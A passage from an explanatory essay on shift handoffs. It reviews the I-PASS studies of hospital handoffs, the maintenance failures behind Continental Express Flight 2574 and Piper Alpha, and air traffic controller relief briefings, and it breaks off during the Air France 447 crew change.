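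Only the last part lets the outgoing doctor check whether the night doctor understood her. If he says he will check the boy's oxygen at eight, she can correct him. By repeating the plan he also accepts the patient, which the Joint Commission's definition of a handoff requires. But his summary can only show whether he understood what she said. If she forgot to mention the rash, he could repeat her words perfectly and still prescribe penicillin, unless he thought to ask about the unusual drug. None of the five parts would correct a wrong diagnosis.

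### The programme around the mnemonic

A card with five headings costs almost nothing, but hospitals in the main studies adopted a much larger programme. Residents took a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, an hour of role-play practice and a computer module. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals built the headings into their electronic records or word-processing templates and ran a publicity campaign with a logo and posters. Training material by O'Toole, Starmer and Calaman for the senior doctors who lead the programme also covers adapting it to local needs.

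Hospitals introduced the mnemonic and the other changes together, so nobody can say how much the mnemonic contributed. The teamwork training alone might have made residents more willing to ask questions, and doctors probably take more care when they know a senior colleague is listening.

### Nine children's hospitals

The main test of I-PASS covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Investigators counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. At each hospital a research nurse read the records five days a week and collected reports from nurses and residents. Two doctors, who did not know which period an incident came from, decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the child.

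| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors, per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Injuries due to error | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors with medicines | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors in taking the history or examining the child | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Other and multifactorial" errors | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Minutes per patient for a spoken handoff | 2.4 | 2.5 |

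Errors fell by 23% and injuries due to error by 30%, both far more than chance would explain, and spoken handoffs took no longer.

Each hospital served as its own comparison, so anything else that changed there in the year between the two counts could have affected the result. The hospitals started in three waves, though, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain it. The nurses also knew which period they were in and might have looked less hard for errors after the change. The rate of injuries not caused by error stayed steady, which counts against this, since a less careful search would have missed some of those too. But about four-fifths of the errors harmed nobody, and those are easier to overlook.

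Errors in history-taking and examination fell from 43 to none, and it is hard to believe that better handoffs prevented them all. That decline and the one in the vague "other and multifactorial" group make up more than half of the total fall. Errors with medicines, by far the largest group, barely changed, although failing to pass on a drug or allergy is a classic handoff error. Perhaps nurses and doctors check prescriptions often enough to catch such omissions, or perhaps incidents were reported or sorted differently in the two periods.

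Results also varied widely by hospital, with errors falling significantly at six of the nine. At one hospital they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without it the overall fall would have been about 17%. At another they rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though that may be due to chance. The content of handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, so better handoff content does not guarantee fewer errors.

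### Coaching in 32 hospitals

The next study was larger but measured harm less directly, through residents' own reports. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed 2,735 residents in 32 hospitals, including 12 outside the big academic centres. Outside experts coached each hospital for 18 months and reviewed its figures every month. Minor harmful events that residents blamed on a handoff fell from 17.5 per person per year before the programme to 9.3 afterwards. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9, also a 47% drop.

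This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the nine hospitals counted every error on the ward, whatever its cause, while these residents reported only events that they connected with handoffs. If accurate, their reports would suggest that a protocol with coaching removes about half of the harm from handoffs. But the residents had spent months learning that I-PASS prevents harm, and then judged from memory, at the end of a rotation, how much harm had occurred. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports a response rate of 58.6% and notes that neither the residents nor the people who scored the handoffs could be kept unaware of the programme.

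Observed handoffs did become more complete. The share that included all five parts rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handoffs and from 10% to 74% for written ones, and the share in which the receiver gave a summary rose from 31% to 83%. But residents may behave differently when nobody is watching. *I-PASS Adherence and Implications for Future Handoff Training* (Hughes and colleagues, 2019) compared observed handoffs with residents' own reports at the Johns Hopkins Children's Center in Baltimore, which took part in the same coaching programme. Adherence to all five parts was above 75% in observed handoffs. In an anonymous survey halfway through the year, only 6 of 51 residents said they used all five parts more than three-quarters of the time when unobserved, and 12 said they did so less than a quarter of the time. The answers were no better at the end of the year.

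Residents skipped the receiver's summary more than any other part, because it was easy to forget, took time or seemed pointless for a simple case. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* reports that emergency doctors also worried about length, and suggests one brief summary after all the patients have been discussed. That saves time, but a doctor who has just heard about fifteen patients is less likely to notice a misunderstanding about one of them.

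Only about half of the Johns Hopkins residents answered, so the true rates are uncertain. Two researchers who worked on both this study and the 32-hospital study held stakes in a company that sells handoff training, which makes this unflattering result more credible. Hughes and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need more observation and feedback, or that residents may sensibly shorten the protocol for patients whom both doctors already know. If residents are right to shorten it, insisting on every part every time would waste effort.

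Pham, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Pragmatic Study* that spoken I-PASS handoffs between residents reduce adverse events. A pragmatic study tests a method under ordinary working conditions, which is useful because the earlier results depended heavily on observers and coaches.

### Randomised trials on the wards

Randomised trials have been less encouraging, though they tested lighter programmes. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, randomised 18 medical teams at Vancouver General Hospital. One doctor covered all 100 or so patients every night, so the day teams handed over only those they thought might need attention. Nine teams had a 45-minute lesson on which patients to hand over and what to say, with practice, a pocket card, and a quiet place and fixed time to meet. The other nine carried on as before.

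The trained teams handed over a third more patients than the others (63 per 1,000 patient-nights, against 47). Reviewers found errors in the care of 12 of the 250 patients the trained teams handed over (4.8%) and 8 of the 196 the others handed over (4.1%). With so few errors, the relative risk of 1.18 has an interval from 0.49 to 2.82, which includes both the 23% fall at the nine children's hospitals and a doubling. The trained teams may also have handed over sicker patients, because they had been taught to hand over patients with abnormal vital signs, unfinished tests or a recent admission.

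The night doctor also ordered tests or treatments for 50% more patients from the trained teams. Tam and colleagues think the cause may be specific instructions, such as a request to give blood if a result came back low. Some of this work would otherwise have waited until morning, and some may have been unnecessary.

*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) tested a version called UW-IPASS in eight intensive care units. The units switched to the new method one after another in random order. This stepped-wedge design separates the method's effect from general changes over time. The trial covered 1,488 handoffs, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and OR Manager reports that communication errors fell by 3% while handoffs took no longer. Doctors felt better prepared for their shifts. However, patients did not leave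 intensive care sooner, spend less time on a ventilator or need the breathing tube replaced less often, according to Salud Equitativa (2018, same title).

A non-randomised study in orthopaedic surgery found a similar gap. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still much better after 18 months, which counters the concern that such programmes fade. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly, but these are crude measures that could easily miss a real benefit.

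AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, concluded in a review that I-PASS "probably improves patient clinical outcomes" and that SBAR, a simpler format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), "may" do so. Most of the data came from academic teaching hospitals. "Probably" seems fair for the whole I-PASS programme, but it would be too strong for a pocket card alone.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

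There is less evidence about anaesthetists, and most of it concerns what they tell each other. *An electronic checklist improves transfer and retention of critical information* (2015) reports that what anaesthetists passed on, and what their replacements remembered, both improved after a hospital introduced a checklist. In *Structured Intraoperative Patient Handover among Anesthesia Providers* (2026), Azizi Darbandi, Gholamzadeh and colleagues report that a structured tool prevented part of the loss, but not all of it, in simulations of several handovers in a row.

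Azizi Darbandi and colleagues also write that structured handovers are associated with fewer complications after surgery, but their review provides little support for this. At least seven of its 17 studies are cohort studies or meta-analyses that examined whether handovers do harm and did not test any handover tool.

The best evidence on patients comes from Saha and Segal's study of 121,077 operations in North Carolina. In 2019 their hospital began encouraging anaesthetists to use a handover tool in the electronic record that listed items such as medicines, blood loss and the provider's concerns. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023) reports that use of the tool rose from about 30% to 90% and that the extra risk after a handover fell at the same time. The study ran from 2016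 to 2021, so its later years include the pandemic, which changed who had surgery and how hospitals worked. In a passage quoted in *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs*, Saha and Segal call the decline modest and say that only a randomised trial could show that the tool caused it.

The University of Texas Health Science Center in Houston is running such a trial, which aims to enrol 4,500 adults having non-cardiac surgery. All of them are due to have a handover for ordinary staffing reasons, and the trial compares an electronic prompt with the usual conversation. It therefore varies the information passed on while every patient still changes anaesthetist. HandiCAP could not do this because none of its hospitals had a standard protocol. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry record, the trial has a crossover design, in which groups switch between the two methods, and the people assessing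 outcomes do not know which method each patient had. The trial began in November 2024 and was due to finish in May 2026. A June 2026 copy of the record, AI Analytics' *Improving Surgical Patient Outcomes Through Implementation of a SemiStructured Intraoperative Anesthesia Handoff*, still lists it as recruiting, and no results appear to have come out by early October.

Even when they do, a finding of no difference may be only weak evidence that the tool has no effect. If about 13.7% of patients have a serious complication, as they did after handovers in the Cleveland study, two groups of 2,250 would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 2.9 percentage points. The trial counts every complication, which raises its power a little, but it randomises by group, which lowers it. The Cleveland study estimated the whole harm of a handover at 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the trial would probably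 miss the benefit of a tool that removed all of it.

### How large a share is that?

Results from the nine children's hospitals allow a rough estimate. Errors there fell by 5.7 per 100 admissions. If better handoffs caused the whole fall, poor handoffs had been causing at least that many errors, and possibly many more. The programme removed 95% of the loss if poor handoffs had been causing 6 errors per 100 admissions, but less than half if they had been causing 12.

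Tam and colleagues cite earlier work that blames poor handoffs for 20 to 24% of medical errors. At these hospitals that would mean 4.9 to 5.9 errors per 100 admissions, so the programme would have removed nearly all the errors caused by handoffs. That is hard to accept, because residents in the later study left something out of a third of their spoken handoffs even with an observer present. Either handoffs cause more errors than the earlier work suggests, or part of the fall in errors came from something else, such as the teamwork training or a change in how staff reported errors.

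The programme produced a small gain per handoff for little extra work. The children stayed about 4.9 days on average, so with two handoffs a day, each admission involved roughly ten. At that rate, the programme would have prevented one error in about 170 handoffs. The handoffs took no longer, so the extra work was the coaching, the observers' time and about three hours of classes per resident.

However, these results don't show that patients would do better with fewer handoffs, because the studies changed how doctors handed over, not how often. If anything, a protocol that works is a reason to have more handoffs, as the simple model of tired workers implied.

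## What happened when unfinished repairs crossed a shift change?

Errors on hospital wards are common enough for researchers to count. Fatal accidents after a faulty repair are much rarer, so the evidence about maintenance handoffs comes mostly from investigations of individual accidents.

### The missing screws on Flight 2574

On 11 September 1991, Continental Express Flight 2574, a small propeller airliner flying from Laredo to Houston, broke up in the air near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. *In-Flight Structural Breakup, Britt Airways, Inc. dba Continental Express Flight 2574*, the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the cause to work on the tail the night before.

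The aircraft was an Embraer 120, which has a T-shaped tail. The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing across the top of the T, is about 20 feet above the ground and has rubber strips (deice boots) along its front edge to clear away ice. In August an inspector found pinholes in both boots, and the airline scheduled replacements for the night of 10 September. To change a boot, mechanics have to remove the whole front edge on that side. About 47 screws hold it from above and another 47 from below.

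The job belonged to the night shift, which started at 22:30. An evening supervisor decided to begin early to help them, and two evening mechanics started on the right side. An inspector, who normally checked other people's work, had an hour to spare and offered to help. He was the smallest of the three, so he climbed on top of the tail. He took out the upper screws on the right side, then those on the left, and left them in a bag on the lifting platform. By the end of the shift the right side was visibly taken apart. The left side looked intact from the hangar floor, but only its lower screws were holding it.

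The night shift could have learned about the left side in five ways. The "neighbouring supervisor" in the table is a second evening supervisor, who had lent the two mechanics and was running a major inspection of another aircraft.

| Route | What happened |
|---|---|
| Work cards for the two boots | They stayed in the night shift's package, so the evening mechanics wrote nothing on them |
| Supervisor in charge of the job to night supervisor | He went home without asking his mechanics for a report or speaking to the night supervisor |
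| Neighbouring supervisor to night supervisor | He said that nobody had started on the left side, and did not go back to him after a mechanic reported at the end of the shift |
| Mechanic to mechanic | An evening mechanic briefed a night mechanic who then wasn't assigned to the aircraft |
| Inspectors' turnover form | The night inspector read it at about 22:05, and the evening inspector made his entry at about 22:30 |

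Even a night inspector who arrived on time would have learned little from the form. The entry recorded only that the evening inspector had helped remove the boots, with no mention of screws or the left side.

The night supervisor nearly found out about the work on the left side. At about 22:00 he saw the inspector lying on that side of the tail, but he asked the neighbouring supervisor instead of the inspector whether work had started there. The neighbouring supervisor looked up and said no. The night supervisor had another aircraft coming in and needed this one for a 07:00 departure, so he decided to change only the right boot and sent the new left one back to stock. After that, nobody on the night shift had a reason to look at the left side. One of his mechanics also asked the neighbouring supervisor whether anyone had worked on the left boot. The supervisor replied, correctly, that he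 didn't think there would be time to change it that evening, but he didn't say whether anyone had worked on it.

Some of this rests on conflicting memories. The evening mechanic felt sure he had told the neighbouring supervisor about the left-hand screws but could not specifically remember doing so, and the supervisor said he had heard nothing about them. The night mechanic who received the briefing said he passed it on, along with the bag of screws, to a colleague working on the tail, but the colleague did not recall this. Investigators interviewed the men days or weeks after 14 people had died, and each had reason to remember his own part favourably.

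The night shift pushed the aircraft outside to make room and worked on it without direct light. A mechanic refitted the right-hand edge between 03:30 and 04:30. He had about a dozen screws left over, which did not worry him because he had replaced many damaged screws with new ones. The night inspector climbed onto the tail to help on the right, and in the dark he didn't notice the row of empty holes on the left.

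He also made only a cursory walk around the tail at the end. Airlines must list the parts on which a faulty repair could endanger the aircraft, called required inspection items, and an inspector has to check any work on them. The cards for the boots had "yes" circled for a required inspection, and the airline's list included stabilizers. But the inspector believed that the boots were not on the list, and the airline's managers later argued the same. In the last check, the night supervisor turned over the card for the left boot, found no entry and sent the aircraft to the gate.

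### Why the first flight landed safely

The aircraft flew to Laredo that morning without incident. One passenger later told investigators that vibrations had rattled his drink can, but others noticed nothing unusual. The crew could not have seen the top of the tail from the ground, and no rule required the airline to tell them about the work.

In flight, the air pushes the front edge back against the stabilizer, which helps to hold it in place even without its upper screws. But the stabilizer also produces downward lift to balance the aircraft, and this pulls the edge away from the upper row of holes. These forces can grow with speed, because air pressure rises with the square of speed. The first flight reached 216 knots at most. On the return flight, the aircraft was flying at 260 knots as it descended, which was within its limit of 272 but made the air pressure about 45% higher. The NTSB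 calculates that the downward force on the stabilizer was at least 30% lower throughout the first flight than when the edge tore off. The stabilizer then lost much of its lift, the nose dropped violently and a wing failed about six and a half seconds later.

### Careless workers or a careless airline?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow proper procedures. It listed the failures of the airline's managers and the regulator to make sure staff followed them as contributing factors. The procedures themselves were adequate. The airline's manual required spoken briefings, turnover forms and notes on the backs of work cards, and the board thought that any one of four people on the evening shift would most likely have prevented the accident by following the manual.

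One board member, John Lauber, dissented. He wanted the probable cause to begin with management's failure to build a culture in which people followed the rules, because he believed the lapses reflected "the normal, accepted way of doing business". The manual provided for a lead mechanic and a lead inspector, but the airline had filled neither post. He thought the resulting confusion about who supervised whom was the most important single cause. Investigators had also found that different employees broke the rules on two earlier jobs on the same aircraft. In one, a mechanic balanced part of the tail on homemade blocks instead of the approved equipment.

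How likely another accident is depends on which side of the disagreement is right. Suppose the four men's lapses are independent. If each fails to report on one job in ten, all four will fail on the same job once in 10,000 jobs. If skipping the report is normal in that hangar and each man skips it half the time, all four will skip it on one job in 16. Retraining the four men would help in the first case but leave most of the danger in place in the second.

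The evidence favours Lauber. The people who worked on the tail that night made up more than a fifth of each shift, too many to dismiss as a few bad workers. FAA's *Continental Express Flight 2574, N33701*, a review by the American aviation regulator, describes an incident 15 months later, when another of the airline's Embraers turned back after the pilots felt a vibration. A mechanic had left 14 screws out of a wing panel, and the inspector had not noticed. This supports Lauber's view of the airline, but a shift change does not appear to have played any part, so it also shows that screws can be left out without a handoff.

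### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two rescuers. Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) condenses his report.

The platform separated condensate, a flammable liquid mixture of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, from its gas. It had two pumps to move the condensate into the oil pipeline to shore. On 6 July pump B was running and pump A was out of service for maintenance. While pump A was out, the day shift also removed a pressure safety valve from its pipework for testing and closed the opening with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the end of the pipe. The valve normally sat on the deck above, so someone standing at the pump could not see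 that it was missing.

Each job had its own permit to work, a form that authorises the job and should ensure that it doesn't conflict with other work in progress (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The valve passed its test, but the workers didn't have time to refit it before the shift ended. Their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day instead of keeping them on for overtime, and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how far the job had got.

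At the evening handover the two shifts discussed the pump but not the valve, and nobody had recorded the valve job in the control room or maintenance logs. The permits for the two jobs did not refer to each other and were probably in different rooms. *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) explains that the control room sorted its permits by location, so the pump and valve permits belonged in different pigeonholes. Suspended permits normally went to the safety office. An operator could therefore check the pump's pigeonhole and find no sign that part of its pipework was missing.

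At 9:45 or 9:50 p.m., pump B stopped and would not restart. Condensate was building up, and the whole platform would eventually shut down unless someone got a pump running. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the night operators knew that the day shift had taken pump A out of service but believed that maintenance hadn't begun, in which case they could have reconnected the pump and started it. A production supervisor fetched pump A's permit and signed it off, and the maintenance supervisor signed it too. Condensate then leaked from the blind flange and exploded at about ten o'clock.

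The inquiry considered this the most likely explanation, but nobody could confirm it. Investigators thought it impractical to recover the equipment from the sea, and nobody who saw the gas cloud or the explosion in that part of the platform survived. Sylvester-Evans, whose firm investigated the cause for the government's lawyers, describes a rival theory in which ice-like solids blocked pump B's pipework and burst a different valve. The lawyers considered this technically possible, but survivors' evidence pointed against it. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported that one lawyer who blamed a badly fitted flange admitted he had no direct evidence of how the workers had fitted it. Counsel for their employer said the truth might never emerge. The evidence that news of the valve was not passed on is stronger than the evidence for exactly how the condensate escaped.

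### How much of the disaster did the handover cause?

The first explosion may have involved as little as 45 kilograms of flammable material, according to Sylvester-Evans, but it broke through firewalls that were not built to withstand explosions, wrecked the control room and started a large oil fire. Twenty minutes later the fire burst a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform. The pipeline held about 450 tonnes of gas, and two more gas pipelines failed later.

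The water system that might have slowed the fire did not work. Staff had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach them. A test that May had also found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst. Managers on the other platforms did not know how serious the fire was and took 30 to 60 minutes to shut them down, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Meanwhile, 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters, where they had waited for instructions and received none.

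Management had known about the risk from the pipelines. Cullen said the company's reports before the disaster had predicted what happened, yet managers had rejected both fireproofing for the steel structure and shut-off valves on the seabed as impractical. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas in the pipelines. A better handover would probably have prevented the explosion that night, but the sprinklers would still have been blocked and the pipelines unprotected when the next leak happened, whatever its cause.

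Lack of information from a day shift had also contributed to a rigger's death nine months earlier, after the night shift improvised during a lifting job without a further permit. The company investigated, but its report did not examine the quality of the handover. Cullen found that Piper Alpha had no set procedure for handovers and little or no monitoring of them. One worker told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on."

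### When a blank record seems to mean "nothing done"

In Houston and on Piper Alpha, the incoming workers found partly dismantled equipment that looked untouched, or as if the job were finished. The records gave them no reason to think otherwise. In Houston the back of the card for the left boot was blank, and on Piper Alpha the pump's permit did not mention the valve.

A blank record can mean that nobody has started a job, or that somebody started it and didn't write it down. If 990 of 1,000 blank cards belong to untouched jobs and ten to started ones, a supervisor who assumes that blank means untouched will be right 99% of the time, and each correct guess will make him more confident. This may be why experienced people on both night shifts relied on the records. To see the danger, they would have had to know how often their colleagues worked without leaving a note.

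The right side of the Embraer's tail was in a worse state at the shift change, with its boot partly off and most of its screws out, but the night shift repaired it properly because anybody could see that it needed work. This suggests that the left side was dangerous because it looked finished. A worker who has to stop halfway may therefore do better to leave the job looking unfinished. If the inspector had not had time to put the left screws back, he could have hung a strip of bright tape from the edge.

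Both jobs were also split between two teams. The evening shift in Houston was working on a job whose paperwork belonged to the night shift. On Piper Alpha, a contractor's fitters removed a valve from a pump that the platform's own staff later restarted. A safety newsletter from IChemE describes a smaller case in which a low-pressure hose burst when a plant restarted after a shutdown. Nobody knew who had connected the hose. Another shift may have done so about six weeks earlier, for a job that never took place, and nobody had logged it.

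### Forms, tags and linked permits

*Shift handover*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides a handover into three parts: the outgoing worker prepares, the two workers exchange information, and the incoming worker cross-checks it. Hospital protocols such as I-PASS cover the exchange and ask the receiver to repeat the plan, but a mechanic can also check the equipment itself. In Houston, someone on top of the tail with a torch would have found the empty holes in a few seconds.

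A written turnover works best when workers write it as they start or stop a job, on a record that stays with the job. The inspectors' form in Houston failed because its writer and its reader used it 25 minutes apart. Requiring workers to confirm that nothing has been done, instead of leaving a blank, would also help. If the card for the left boot had required somebody to sign that all the screws were in place, the night supervisor could not have released the aircraft without sending someone up to look.

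Tags and locks put the warning on the equipment, where someone who missed the handover can see it. A tag on pump A's controls saying "safety valve removed" would have been in front of the operators as they prepared to start it, and a lock would have been harder to ignore. But someone has to attach them, and in Houston nobody even filled in a card. The inspector who took out the screws seems to have thought his colleagues knew.

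Permits can also be linked by the equipment they cover. If both permits had listed pump A and the control room had filed them together, the supervisor who collected one would have found the other. A stricter system would not let anybody sign off the pump until the valve's permit was closed as well. Software can check for such conflicts automatically, and HSE (2005), the regulator's guidance on permits, covers electronic systems. Inspectors of major hazard sites now look for communication failures in permit systems, according to HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*. The forms still differ between companies because Cullen thought a single industry standard was neither necessary nor practicable, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Offshore Installations*.

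In American aviation, the NTSB asked for clearer definitions of the parts that need a required inspection, and for a study of ways to tell pilots about recent maintenance. In 2000 the FAA issued guidelines for training maintenance staff in communication. It says this training encourages mechanics to pass on safety information directly, whatever their rank.

None of these measures helps much if people ignore them. Continental Express already had turnover forms, and Piper Alpha already had permits. On Piper Alpha, operators often signed off jobs without inspecting the site, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk. The lead safety operator monitored the system but reported no problems, and according to the Oil & Gas Journal, Cullen criticized the company for taking this silence as a sign that all was well. That is the same mistake as trusting a blank card. After the Texas crash,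 government inspectors examined Continental Express's maintenance and found very few safety deficiencies, and none in its shift turnovers. The NTSB suggested that the inspectors should also have watched turnovers on every shift and followed some randomly chosen jobs from start to finish.

### What two disasters can prove

The two cases prove that one unreported step in a repair can kill people even when several workers know about it and could each report it. They also show which safeguards failed and therefore need strengthening. One case is enough to disprove an airline's belief that its turnover forms make such an accident impossible.

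The accident reports do not show how often handing over an unfinished repair leads to a crash, because nobody counted the handoffs that went well. Suppose an airline had one such crash in three years. If ten unfinished jobs crossed a shift change every night, that would be one crash in about 11,000 handoffs. If only one did, it would be one in about 1,100.

Nobody counted the careless handoffs that did no harm. The NTSB thought a thorough review of earlier turnover records might have revealed more gaps in the paperwork. Lauber understood that the board had cut short its own review of the maintenance records to accommodate the regulator's inspection team. A full review could have shown whether the crew's behaviour was unusual that night. If they skipped the forms just as often on nights when nothing went wrong, the missing entries alone cannot explain why this aircraft crashed and the others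 did not, though the forms may still have mattered.

The cases also provide little evidence about whether fewer handoffs would make maintenance safer in general. Both handoffs were avoidable, since the night shift in Houston could have done the whole job and the fitters on Piper Alpha might have finished with some overtime. But many repairs take longer than any one crew can safely work, so another crew has to take over partway through.

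## How do controllers and pilots hand over a situation that will not wait?

The tail of the Embraer in Houston was in the same state at midnight as at half past ten, so a supervisor who doubted the briefing could have sent somebody up to look. Aircraft in flight keep moving while one air traffic controller briefs the next. Two airliners 40 nautical miles apart when the briefing starts, each flying towards the other at 480 knots, would meet two and a half minutes later. Controllers who handle aircraft between airports usually have to keep them at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The incoming controller therefore needs to know where the aircraft are, where they will be in a few minutes, and what the outgoing controller was planning to do.

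### The position relief briefing

American controllers work under FAA Order JO 7110.65, which has an appendix on relieving a colleague. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, a study by the FAA's medical research institute, describe four steps in the 2006 edition:

1. The incoming controller reviews the position before anybody briefs them.
2. The outgoing controller briefs them aloud from a checklist, and the conversation is recorded.
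3. The incoming controller takes over responsibility for the position.
4. The outgoing controller stays to check that the sector (the block of airspace they control) is still safe.

The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* for the current edition adds that controllers must display the checklist during all phases of the briefing.

The preview starts with written material on weather, equipment and procedures. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes also looking around the radar room to see whether colleagues are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens. The spoken briefing then covers what the radar may not make obvious. Its checklist includes aircraft cleared to depart that haven't taken off, aircraft still in the sector that the next sector has already accepted, and agreements with other controllers.

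Bailey and colleagues adapt a model by researchers at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, to explain how an incoming controller should think through a handover. She recalls how the sector normally looks, watches the traffic and the outgoing controller's actions, and guesses what is going on. She uses the briefing to test those guesses and to work out his plan, then imagines the next few minutes under that plan. If she foresees a conflict that he didn't mention, she raises it, and they decide whether to resolve it before or after she takes over.

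It is risky for an incoming controller to rely on a feel for the sector instead of learning the outgoing controller's plan. Suppose he has let two aircraft converge because he means to turn one of them in six minutes. An experienced replacement may recognise the traffic pattern and feel ready, without knowing that it is safe only if she turns that aircraft. As with I-PASS, repeating the briefing aloud would not reveal a turn he never mentioned.

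Nobody can observe this mental work directly. After an error, investigators can play the recording to check whether the controllers used the checklist and covered everything on it, but a complete briefing doesn't prove that the newcomer understood the traffic.

### Are the first minutes after a relief more dangerous?

In American air traffic control, an operational error usually means that a controller let aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Most of these errors are mild. Of 1,293 errors in one set of records from 2001 to 2003, the aircraft kept at least 90% of the required distance in 333 cases and less than 34% in 15.

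For decades, more of these errors came in the first ten minutes on position than in any later ten minutes. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which each of the first three ten-minute intervals contained about 15% to 18% of all errors. This surprised researchers, because tired people usually make more mistakes. Della Rocco (1999), in *The Role of Shift Work and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control*, had already searched existing databases for links with fatigue for a joint FAA and NASA project. A poor relief briefing seemed the obvious cause of the early errors, and the FAA often concentrated on the briefing when it tried to reduce them.

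But few stints last more than 80 minutes, so controllers have fewer chances to make errors late in a stint than in its first ten minutes. To know whether the early minutes are dangerous, researchers needed records of ordinary work as well as errors, and labour agreements had prevented the release of those records.

Bailey (2012) eventually obtained them for 2006. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* covers 1,397,206 stints at the six en route centres with the most errors that year, and the 290 errors that radar controllers made there. The table compares the errors with the time worked, assuming that stints ending within an interval ended halfway through it on average. It leaves out the two errors made after more than two hours because the figures do not show how long those stints lasted.

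| Minutes on position | Errors | Share of errors | Share of time worked | Errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 18% | 18% | 23 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 15% | 17% | 21 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 17% | 15% | 27 |
| 30–40 | 36 | 13% | 13% | 23 |
| 40–60 | 49 | 17% | 19% | 21 |
| 60–80 | 41 | 14% | 11% | 33 |
| 80–120 | 17 | 6% | 7% | 21 |

The early peak disappears when errors are compared with time worked, because the first ten minutes contained 18% of both. A controller who had just taken over was no more likely to make an error in the next minute than one who had been there for half an hour. The error rate was highest 60 to 80 minutes after taking over, when controllers made 41 errors, compared with about 30 at the average rate. Bailey wonders whether fatigue is the cause but says the data are insufficient to tell.

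Bailey himself allows for a larger effect from the relief. He divides the errors in each interval by the number of controllers still on position, and gets 0.004% for the first ten minutes and 0.003% for the second. He calculates that if the relief caused the difference, it caused 14 of the 52 early errors, or 27%. He warns that this reasoning cannot explain a similar rise in the third interval. Rounding is a bigger problem, because the same calculation with the unrounded figures, 0.0037% and 0.0034%, gives only four or five errors, or about 9%.

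The comparison can't prove that reliefs are harmless. Chance could easily have changed the number of early errors by 14 either way, so a real increase of about a quarter could have gone undetected. Bailey and colleagues also found, from the accounts of individual errors, that replacements mostly happened when traffic was light enough to make them safe. If controllers have fewer aircraft in the first ten minutes than later, the same number of errors per hour means more errors per aircraft. The reliefs studied also already included a preview and a checklist, so the flat rate doesn't show what would happen without them.

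The investigators' judgments don't help much either. Of 1,965 errors from 2001 to 2004, they blamed the relief briefing for 455 (23%), but 79% of those happened after the first ten minutes. Only 37 of the 455 reports included any detail about what had gone wrong with the briefing. Bailey and colleagues also heard that investigators commonly recorded any breach of procedure, such as not using the checklist, even when it had nothing to do with the error.

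Among the 37 detailed cases, investigators cited an incoming controller who didn't use briefed information nine times in the first ten minutes, and an incomplete briefing five times. Bailey and colleagues draw attention to this difference, which could easily be due to chance. Still, it is a reminder that completing a checklist doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

### The captain's rest on Air France 447

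Airline crews face the same problem on long flights, when pilots take turns to rest. Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board, including a captain and two co-pilots. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, the trouble began at 02:10, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 02:14, killing everyone.

 

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the change of crew from the cockpit voice recording. At about 01:55 the captain woke the second co-pilot, who came to the cockpit at 01:59 and took the captain's seat on the left. The first co-pilot, who was flying from the right seat, briefed him while the captain listened. The briefing covered the turbulence behind and ahead of them, the cloud they were in, the warm air that kept them from climbing,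 and a failed data connection with the control centre in Dakar. The captain supplied the Dakar radio frequencies.

The handoff conveyed the facts, but the captain gave no instructions for the belt of tropical storms the aircraft was about to cross and did not respond to the flying pilot's wish to climb. He also never told both co-pilots together who would be in charge. He had implied that it was the flying pilot, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while the colleague who had just sat down had 4,479.

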